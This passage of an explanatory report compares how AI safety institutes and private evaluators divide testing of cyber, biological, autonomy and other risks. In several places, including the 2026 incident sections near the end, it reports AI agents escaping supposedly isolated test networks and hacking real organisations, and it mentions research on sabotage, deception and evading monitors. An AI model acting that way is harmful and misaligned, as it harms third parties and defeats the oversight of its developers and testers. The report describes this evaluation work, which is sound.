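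Kyle also gave the institute new work. A criminal misuse team would study crime with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download. He kept loss of control within the remit, telling Onwurah, and the Commons on the same day (Parallel Parliament, 2025), that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

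People disagreed about how much had changed. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* describes the new name as a significant departure from the original mandate. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The published record mostly supports Hogarth, since none of UK AISI's blog posts from before the change mentions bias in its title or summary. Staff may have done work on bias that these short descriptions leave out, but the change probably ruled out future work on bias more than it ended existing projects.

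The institute also continued to study social effects. In September 2025 it published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters, and in December a large study in *Science* of how AI persuades people. Misinformation was part of the 2023 remit, so the institute kept some of that remit under a different heading.

### What UK AISI works on now

UK AISI says its evaluations cover cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities, and safeguards. It also researches societal resilience, or how well society can cope with AI's effects. Since early 2025, its posts have also covered alignment and crime.

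| Domain | Examples of the institute's work |
|---|---|
| Cyber | Simulated attacks on computer networks; how quickly models' hacking ability is growing |
| Chemistry and biology | Whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information |
| Autonomy | Whether models can copy themselves or break out of the closed environments used for testing |
| Safeguards | Automated attacks that get past the best-defended models |
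| Alignment and control | Whether models would sabotage AI safety research; whether a company's monitors would catch misbehaviour |
| Criminal misuse | How much models help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime |
| Societal resilience and human influence | Persuasion; flattery of users; whether a model admits to being an AI when someone asks |

These domains don't correspond neatly to teams. The Red Team, for example, attacks safeguards and also runs many of the alignment tests.

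The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of testing, gives some idea of where its effort goes. DSIT, the government department that houses the institute, highlights four findings in its summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Two are about cyber. Models' success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and the length of some cyber tasks they could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. In software engineering, models completed hour-long tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. In biology and chemistry, they outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work.

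The summary also reports that the institute's experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested, but finding a general method took several hours on newer models, compared with minutes on the previous generation. On autonomy, they found early signs of relevant abilities but no harmful spontaneous behaviour.

The government said the report would become a regular publication, but the institute's blog listed no second edition by late November 2026, and parts of the first are out of date. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that the cyber doubling time had shortened. Later that year it disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute has since examined the incident as an alignment failure, so the cyber test also provided evidence about loss of control.

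UK AISI's more recent posts also lean towards cyber. Of the 41 it published between January and October 2026, at least seven measure how well models can hack. Only two come from the chemistry and biology team, both from late October. One tests a safeguard for AI models of proteins, and the other is the study of rebuilding biological tools. The number of posts is a poor measure of testing, though, because much of the institute's work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, may be too sensitive to publish. That work covers models' scientific abilities that could serve both civilian and military ends.

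### How the United States divided the domains in 2024

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In October 2024, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* set out the roles of the institute and the security agencies. The institute became the government's main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. It would lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for "system autonomy". Where appropriate, the tests would also address civil rights, including privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

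Under the memorandum, the institute was to test at least two frontier models before release if companies cooperated, according to Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security and Trustworthiness*. Besides weapons and hacking risks, it would check whether a model could behave maliciously on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The institute also had to write guidance for testers that included societal risks, such as using AI to harass or impersonate people, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

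Other agencies would run tests that needed secret information or special expertise. According to Lawfare, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, took on cyber threats. The Department of Homeland Security took on chemical and biological threats, in coordination with other agencies, and the Department of Energy took on nuclear and radiological ones.

The Department of Energy led all tests of nuclear risk, including unclassified ones. It already had the expertise, since it includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The two had to develop a systematic way to test models, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. The department also had to report to the president each year on AI's nuclear and radiological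 risks, according to AIP.

Biology was harder to assign to a single agency. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) describes a plan that gave the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute 210 days to draw up a roadmap for classified biological tests, in consultation with the Department of Defense. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. Any government that runs such tests faces this risk, because measuring how well a model could help design a weapon can look much like weapons development.

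In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate the many agencies involved, with staff from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. Its current status is unclear. Neither the Commerce Department's 2025 instructions to the institute nor the June 2026 executive order on AI security mentions it, though both require coordination among many of the same agencies.

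### What changed under Trump

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs CAISI to lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

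That list omits autonomy and civil rights, which were both in the 2024 memorandum. The words "such as" allow for other risks, and loss of control is easier to describe as demonstrable after the incidents of 2026 than it was when Lutnick wrote. But CAISI has no explicit instruction to test for loss of control, whereas Kyle told Parliament that UK AISI would consider risks from the models themselves.

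Lutnick also gave CAISI tasks that are more about competition between countries. It assesses how American AI compares with that of foreign adversaries, and whether adversaries' models contain hidden weaknesses or spread their governments' influence. It also represents American interests against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because CAISI was supposed to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

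Two directives in June 2026 then changed how agencies divide the work. The first, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the classified cyber framework mentioned earlier. The NSA director decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones.

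The second directive, NSPM-11, replaced the 2024 memorandum entirely. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the old memorandum as outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to the secretaries of energy, war and homeland security, among others, but not to the secretary of commerce, who received the 2024 memorandum.

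The 2024 division is therefore no longer in force as Biden wrote it:

| Domain | Assigned in October 2024 | Position since the 2025 and 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AI Safety Institute (unclassified), NSA (classified) | CAISI (unclassified); Treasury, NSA and CISA (classified) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute (unclassified), Homeland Security with other agencies (classified) | CAISI (unclassified); the 2024 basis for the classified tests is gone |
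| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | The 2024 basis is gone |
| Autonomy | AI Safety Institute | Not among the risks Lutnick listed |
| Civil rights, bias and privacy | AI Safety Institute, where appropriate | Not among the risks Lutnick listed |

The agencies may still be testing models without the 2024 memorandum. The Department of Energy still has the nuclear scientists, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CAISI to work with the department. CAISI's own role doesn't depend on the memorandum, since its current instructions come from Lutnick.

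The centre is in a weak position, however. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. By November 2026 the centre had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered agencies in September to use the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

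In October, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will also review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents. Trump hasn't announced that any testing will move to the Force, but the Force could recommend this in its report, which is due around the start of February 2027.

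### The case for a narrow security mandate

The most practical reason for an institute to concentrate on security is its access to classified information, which Thurnherr and colleagues emphasise. Kyle's letter also lists the defence scientists and cyber specialists UK AISI works with. Universities and charities can test for bias without such access or expertise, so a government with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on tests that nobody else can run.

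In early 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute's survival was in doubt, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's essay *On the US AI Safety Institute* that assessing threats such as engineered diseases and large cyberattacks is plainly the government's job, whichever party is in power. He thought the Biden administration's definition of "AI safety", which ranged from biased algorithms to human extinction, was too broad to build an effective policy around. The breadth also made the subject polarising. People who objected to what they saw as political bias in AI products blamed it on safety policy, and many in Washington wrongly believed that the institute was involved in censoring AI.

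Events partly support Ball. The American institute survived under a new president who had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes a statement that attributes the survival of the institute's core mission to support from both parties, industry and the public. But the narrower mandate didn't bring the centre stable leadership or the larger budget that Ball wanted.

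Ball also thought that evaluations in general concentrated too much on a small set of catastrophic risks. In the longer term, he wanted the institute to help others build tests for ordinary uses of AI, such as updating patient records in a hospital. One reader replied that focused organisations are more likely to succeed, and that existing regulators should pay for tests in their own industries.

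### The case against

Critics worry that government bodies will no longer test for harms outside national security. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He also believes officials should publicly explain decisions this important. Under the June 2026 order, the government shares its classified cyber assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the public may never learn the results.

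The two alternatives Kyle named don't clearly fill the gap, though he would say his department still deals with bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance is meant to support responsible adoption of AI across the economy. Kyle didn't say that either would test frontier models for bias. In the United States, Lutnick didn't name another body to take over the civil rights tests.

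The American memorandum called for civil rights tests only "as appropriate", and Ball, writing four months later, said he knew of nothing the institute had published that promoted a progressive agenda. The critics therefore have a stronger case that the public lost tests the institute might have run than that it lost existing ones.

Close ties with security agencies also create problems. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took UK AISI's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence. It warned that such use could itself endanger national security, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess what models can do. Still, if the armed forces came to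 rely on these models, an institute that depends on defence scientists might find it awkward to publish bad news about the models.

In the United States, there is also concern about CAISI's independence from the White House. Some of the critics interviewed by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could raise its profile and funding. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, questions what government testers are for if the largest companies are also encouraged to test their own models and hire outside evaluators. One answer is to run classified tests, but CAISI's instructions limit the tests it leads to unclassified ones.

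## Which risks do the EU AI Office and the other national institutes test?

In the European Union, the list of risks comes from rules that accompany the AI Act rather than from a minister's instructions to an institute. The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could cause harm on a very large scale. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces those duties. Institutes in countries such as Singapore, Japan and India have devoted more of their published work to languages, finished applications and everyday harms.

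### Four risks that developers must always assess

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how a company can meet its duties under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that signing is voluntary and that following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

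According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to assess four risks for every model it covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, such as a model persuading or deceiving people in ways that hurt them

The EU's list of four risks is broader than some developers' formal categories, so a company that signs the Code must assess manipulation and nuclear weapons even if its own framework omits them. The list doesn't include the automation of AI research, which OpenAI and Anthropic both assess. A signatory would have to cover it as part of loss of control or add it as a further risk.

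The Code requires signatories to look for further risks, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. They must list candidate risks, study the nature and sources of each, and decide which ones their model poses. They must also consider serious incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office. SaferAI's study of twelve company frameworks found that most companies promised almost nothing of this kind.

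But the developer decides which of the extra risks apply. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) quotes a Commission list of systemic risks that includes threats to fundamental rights alongside the other four. Under the Code, a company could consider those threats and conclude that its model doesn't pose them, which it can't do with cyberattacks.

For each risk it identifies, a signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could occur and gathers background evidence, such as records of past incidents. It then evaluates the model, estimates the risk, and keeps monitoring after release. It compares the estimate with its own criteria for an acceptable risk. EU rules specify which domains a developer must test but let the developer propose how much risk is acceptable. The developer must justify its criteria in a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted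 copy, so officials can challenge a lenient standard.

A signatory must complete this whole process before it puts a model on the EU market, and report the results to the AI Office. At other times, it needs to run only lighter tests, at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training, and look more closely if a result is worrying. As with UK AISI's three tiers, a light test could miss a risk.

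To limit repetition, the Code also does not require companies to redo an assessment that is still appropriate, and it encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

### When developers need outside evaluators

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises two exceptions: the model has already been proven comparably safe, or the company has made reasonable efforts to secure evaluators and failed.

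When evaluators take part, the company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Most evaluators had considerably less access than this at the end of 2025.

The exception for comparably safe models could spare evaluators from repeating their work after each minor update, but it depends on someone correctly judging that two models are alike in the ways that affect safety. For example, comparing only the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed that Astra is harder to monitor.

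The exception for failed searches matters most in fields with few specialists, such as biosecurity. A developer could search in good faith, find that every suitable group is busy, and release the model without an outside assessment.

### What the AI Office can test itself

The AI Office can also evaluate models, under the European Commission's *Article 92*, a provision of the AI Act. It must first consult a board that represents the member states. It can then test a model for either of two reasons:

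- The information it has obtained from the developer isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The panel has 60 members, chosen for expertise in areas such as model evaluation, according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), an American non-profit with a researcher on the panel. The Commission can appoint panel members or other independent experts to carry out tests on its behalf.

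Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. McNeil reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, from new firms to OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, and it can fine a company that breaks the rules or cut off its access to the EU market.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access that the European Commission can demand, including a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), source code and hosting infrastructure. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can require more than the employee-level access that Anthropic voluntarily gave METR's researchers.

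The Commission can also make a company turn off any logging that would record the tests. This is useful because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them well. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and a first assessment suggests a breach of the Act.

UK AISI has more testing experience than the AI Office but no comparable legal power. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when there is cause for concern, but doesn't require it to test every new model, or any model before release. The Office still needs good tests, and it has paid outside organisations to build many of them.

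### Buying tests one risk at a time

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for help with assessing general-purpose models. The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official notice for the tender, divides the work into six contracts, or lots. Five lots each cover a type of risk:

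| Lot | Risk | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, which arise from how AI and society affect each other | €1.2 million |

The remaining lot pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing agents, whatever the risk.

The contractors for the five risks have similar tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and what test scores should cause concern. They then build new tests that only the Commission can see, and fit existing public tests into the same scheme. On request, they carry out more complex work, such as red-teaming and uplift studies. They also brief the Commission regularly on new models and incidents.

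FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot, according to its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its three subcontractors include GovAI, which works on threat modelling. The contract runs for three years. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor.

The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks, together with organisations including the Dutch research institute TNO and Algorithm Audit. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code.

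The tender is an example of the joint development with paid contractors that Thurnherr and colleagues describe. It also pays for work on manipulation and sociotechnical risks, which developers have less reason to fund. The two lots covering these risks are the smallest of the five, but they contractually require several years of work.

If each of the six lots lasts about three years, their combined value is roughly €3 million a year, well below even CAISI's budget.

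Dividing the work by risk could also leave gaps between contractors. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for instance, involved both hacking ability and loss of control. A cyber contractor might study how the agents got in, while a loss-of-control contractor studied why they tried. The AI Office would have to make sure someone examined the two together.

The CBRN contract also shows how few specialists there are. SecureBio (2026) describes it as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. OpenAI also works with SecureBio, so a mistake in SecureBio's approach could affect two public bodies and a leading developer.

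These links could also limit SecureBio's later work for the Commission. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contract the expert has had with that model's developer or another developer over at least the previous 12 months, and whether they share staff or resources. Such links don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the Commission might reasonably use a group's test and ask someone else to run it.

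### Eight smaller programmes

Most other governments with an AI safety institute built it from existing organisations. The table shows each programme's original form and an early example of its priorities or published work.

| Country | Form | Priorities or published work |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University, designated as the institute in 2024 | Tests of finished applications and of Asian languages |
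| Japan | A body within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government agency | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
| South Korea | Part of a state-funded electronics research institute | Technical failures, misuse and loss of control |
| Canada | A federal research programme that works through a research charity, CIFAR, and the National Research Council | Research grants, including work on AI-generated evidence in court |
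| Australia | A team in the industry department, announced in November 2025 | Monitoring new abilities and advising regulators |
| France | INESIA, which coordinates existing public bodies and has no legal status of its own | National security risks, support for regulators, and the reliability of models |
| India | A network of universities and other partners around a central hub | Tools to detect deepfakes, and work on bias |
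| Kenya | No dedicated institute when the country joined the international network in 2024 | Kiswahili in the network's joint tests |

In Singapore, much of the testing is done by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a regulator that works alongside the national institute. In late 2024 it held a red-teaming challenge in which people from nine Asian countries tested models for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages. A model that avoids a stereotype in English may repeat it in another language, and testers from outside Asia might not recognise stereotypes that are obvious to people who live there.

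In 2025 Singapore also ran a pilot that paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations already using generative AI. The testers examined whole applications, such as a customer service assistant, rather than the underlying model. An application combines a model with instructions, company data and other software, any of which can cause a failure, so testing the model alone wouldn't show whether a bank's chatbot reveals one customer's details to another. A chatbot could also pass its tests even if the model inside it would help with a cyberattack.

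Japan has done more to advise testers than to publish results on individual models. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) lists ten things to check, without specifying which to test first. Some, such as security and high-risk uses, also concern the larger institutes. Others are closer to ordinary product quality, including fairness, privacy, data quality and whether a system can explain its output. The guide is broad enough for companies that buy models as well as those that build them.

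India's programme has paid for tools to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices. The government selected several of these projects in 2025, including one that aims to identify cloned voices in real time. The tools look for harmful material after somebody has made it, so they provide little evidence about which models would make it or how easily a user could get round those models' safeguards.

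The institutes' international network also tested agents for risks of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in July 2025. These risks made up half of the exercise and cybersecurity made up the other half, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

### Specialisation, or limited means?

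The pattern could be a sensible division of work, and language testing is the best evidence for this. Singapore and Kenya can find native speakers who know local law, slang and customs much more easily than the AI Office can. Their tests add information even when a larger institute has already tested the same model in English. This fits the specialisation between countries that Thurnherr and colleagues suggested.

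Singapore's interest in applications looks deliberate too. It is a small country that buys most of its frontier models from abroad, so it has more influence over how its banks and hospitals use them than over how an American company trains them.

But the smaller programmes might have ended up with much the same work even without a planned division. Tests for bias, fraud and specific applications usually need only the access that any customer has, while tests for advanced weapons risks can require much more. A new institute with a small staff and no frontier developer nearby would probably start with the easier tests. Australia and Kenya joined the network before either had a dedicated institute, so their early choices are unlikely to reflect an established specialism.

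Domestic policy explains some of the rest. India was already funding research on trustworthy AI, and deepfakes were a prominent political concern there. France gave INESIA a role in national security because the prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps run it. Canada's institute supports a research community that the country had spent years building.

The published priorities also overlap more than they would if the institutes had planned how to divide the work. South Korea included loss of control in its institute's remit, and France included security risks, although Britain already worked on both. The AI Office has divided the domains among its contractors but covers all of them itself. These governments may have good reason not to rely entirely on a foreign institute.

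The institutes would more clearly be specialising if one dropped a kind of test because it trusted another's results. The language work comes closest to this, since each country supplies something the others would struggle to produce. Limited access and domestic politics seem enough to explain the work on fraud, deepfakes and applications.

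## What do independent evaluators specialise in?

Private evaluators are typically non-profits that concentrate on one domain or one type of test, according to Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field as of December 2025. For example, OpenAI, the European Commission and CAISI all use SecureBio to test for biological risk, and other domains have equally well-known specialists. Brundage's co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have direct experience of the field, but some of their employers could benefit from the expansion of outside auditing that the paper recommends.

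### The main organisations

| Organisation | Specialism | Recent work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | How well models work on their own, especially at AI research | Led an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers | Examined GPT-6 Astra's alignment |
| SecureBio | Biological risks | Tested Astra's biological abilities, including without the usual safeguards |
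| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Ran hacking exercises for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |
| Gray Swan | Attacks on safeguards | Tried to hijack Astra with hidden instructions |
| FAR.AI | Attacks on safeguards | Leads the group building CBRN tests for the EU AI Office |

These labels are rough, since some evaluators also work outside their specialism. METR is known for testing autonomy, but its staff also investigated a hacking incident. FAR.AI specialises in attacking safeguards, but now also leads work on tests for weapons risks.

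Transluce specialises in a method rather than a risk domain. It emphasises white-box evaluation, which examines the activity inside a model as well as its answers. This could help in any domain, for example by showing whether a model that scores poorly in biology is concealing knowledge. Eleos AI works on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. The possible harm here is to the model itself, so this work doesn't obviously fit into the usual lists of risk domains.

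Some evaluators are generalists. Scale AI, which runs a research lab for evaluations, announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The two would develop tests together, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale would run them for any developer that volunteered. A developer could test its model once and share the results with institutes in several countries. Scale, which had a commercial interest in the arrangement, argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities of their own.

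Because contracts often restrict what evaluators can disclose, it's easier to find out who tested a model than what they found.

Two METR projects went well beyond a set of test questions. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also considered how capable OpenAI's models were likely to become, using what the company had told it privately about its expectations. This let METR comment on risks from models that didn't exist yet. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, examining Anthropic's methods, test results, safeguards and plans for using the models. It read an unredacted document, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic had good reason for the redactions. Brundage and colleagues consider this review one of the first real audits of a frontier developer, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

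### Why they specialise

Independent evaluators probably specialise mainly because qualified people are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says the field particularly needs people who combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in an area such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Independent evaluators are also small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, while UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff. An organisation with 20 employees would struggle to hire enough virologists, hackers and experts on deception to test all three areas well.

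Test environments are another reason. A realistic hacking test needs a simulated network, and UK AISI spent five months building one. An evaluator that has built such a network can reuse it for many clients. Irregular does this on a large scale, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*. It runs models from several developers at once, sometimes with hundreds of copies of each. This saves the developers from employing large teams to do the same tests by hand.

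Developers also have to trust an evaluator before they hand over a model without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum expects evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any. This favours organisations that have already worked with a developer. A newcomer might have better tests but lack a record of keeping a dangerous model secure, and it can't easily build that record without access.

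Funding also affects what evaluators specialise in. Evaluators get most of their funding from philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR doesn't take payment from developers for independent assessments, so it needs other funders. Irregular raised $80 million from investors, who will expect it to find customers. Cyber risk suits such a company because developers already pay for help with it, whereas AI welfare has no comparable market.

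When evaluators have more requests than they can handle, they also choose which ones to accept. Brundage and colleagues say they consider how risky a system is and how much they would learn from the job, for example by trying a new kind of access. Choosing jobs they can learn from helps the field develop better methods. But an evaluator that chooses this way might turn down a routine repeat of an old test on a new model, even if nobody else plans to do it.

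### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum describes three reasons for a developer to bring in an outside assessor:

- To confirm the developer's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its evidence supports its conclusions. A biologist might check, for instance, whether questions about laboratory protocols really measure the hardest step in making a weapon.
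- To test the model with different methods. The Forum gives METR's tasks on AI research and Apollo's techniques for detecting scheming as examples. It also includes attacks on safeguards, the kind of work Gray Swan does.
- To supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The outsider may design a test for the company's internal use and never judge the model's safety.

Demand for independent evaluators is so specialised partly because companies can hire outside experts when they need them, instead of keeping a permanent team for every risk. A company may, for example, need a few excellent virologists for several weeks.

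The Forum says developers decide when to bring in outside evaluators and how deeply to involve them. It considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or has reached a dangerous level of ability, or relies on new kinds of safeguards. It suggests a limited check may be enough for models far below that level.

This seems a sensible use of scarce experts, but somebody has to judge how close the model is. If the developer's own tests underestimate the model, it may see no need for the outsider who could have found the mistake. A light outside check of every frontier model would reduce this problem, provided the evaluator could choose some of the questions.

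The Forum also disagrees with Brundage and colleagues about access. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and it emphasises protecting training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues want auditors eventually to have access comparable to that of a company's trusted engineers. They also worry about leaks, but they would guard against them through secure working arrangements, such as showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises. An assessor with the minimum information can answer the question the company asked, but is less likely to notice that the company should have asked a different one.

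### What evaluators get to see

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

- With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached its answer, such as its chain of thought.
- White-box access covers the model's weights, architecture and all its internal activity.
- "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as training data, source code, company documents and versions that don't refuse requests.

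The survey found that most evaluators had only the first kind of access. Even the pilots that gave METR and Apollo more were limited. As of January 2026, the deepest known access consisted of some internal documents, chains of thought, models without refusal training, private assurances from the company and a single interview with an employee. Anthropic's decision to give METR researchers employee-level access was therefore a large change, at least for one evaluator at one company.

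Evaluators also rarely have more than a few weeks with a model before release, and sometimes have only days. They may face tight limits on how many questions they can send, or software faults that appear only after hours of testing. A developer may update the model halfway through, which invalidates the earlier results, or substitute a weaker version when its servers are busy. Such problems can make a model look less capable than it is. Developers also often refuse to promise that they won't train on the evaluator's questions, so a good test may be unreliable for the next model.

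The law hasn't yet settled how much access evaluators should receive. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

Outside testing is also narrow in scope. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers share non-public information, the tests mainly cover deception and biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Most tests cover what the model can do in a single use, and few cover long-term use or the company that developed it.

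Evaluators such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs often test whether a single system resists attack. But a criminal could split a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks and spread them over several accounts. Whether the company would notice depends on how it monitors all its users. To test that monitoring fairly, an evaluator would have to break the terms of use from an ordinary customer account, rather than one the company has exempted from its normal rules. The evaluator would therefore need the company to promise not to ban or sue it.

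Brundage and colleagues also knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, for example of whether employees feel able to report a problem. Ordinary computer security audits are much more developed, and some leading developers hire conventional auditors to do them. Fewer outsiders test for threats specific to AI, such as the theft of model weights.

Developers vary in how much they disclose about outside testing. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had worked with them less consistently up to the end of 2025.

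### The same few names

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra names SecureBio, Apollo and Gray Swan, and the same organisations turn up elsewhere. These are some of the links that have become public:

| Developer | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, Gray Swan, Irregular, METR, SecureBio |
| Anthropic | Irregular, METR |
| Google | Irregular |
| Meta | Irregular |

The list is incomplete, and the real overlap may be larger. Gray Swan, for example, tests several leading models before release, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

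An evaluator that works for several companies can compare their models on the same test and use what it learns from one model to improve its tests of the next. But a mistake in its method could affect every client, a risk that also applies to SecureBio's biology tests.

### One error at Irregular

In the summer of 2026, this kind of dependence affected four developers at once. Irregular had tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in simulated networks that were supposed to have no connection to the internet. Some of the models got online and broke into the systems of real organisations.

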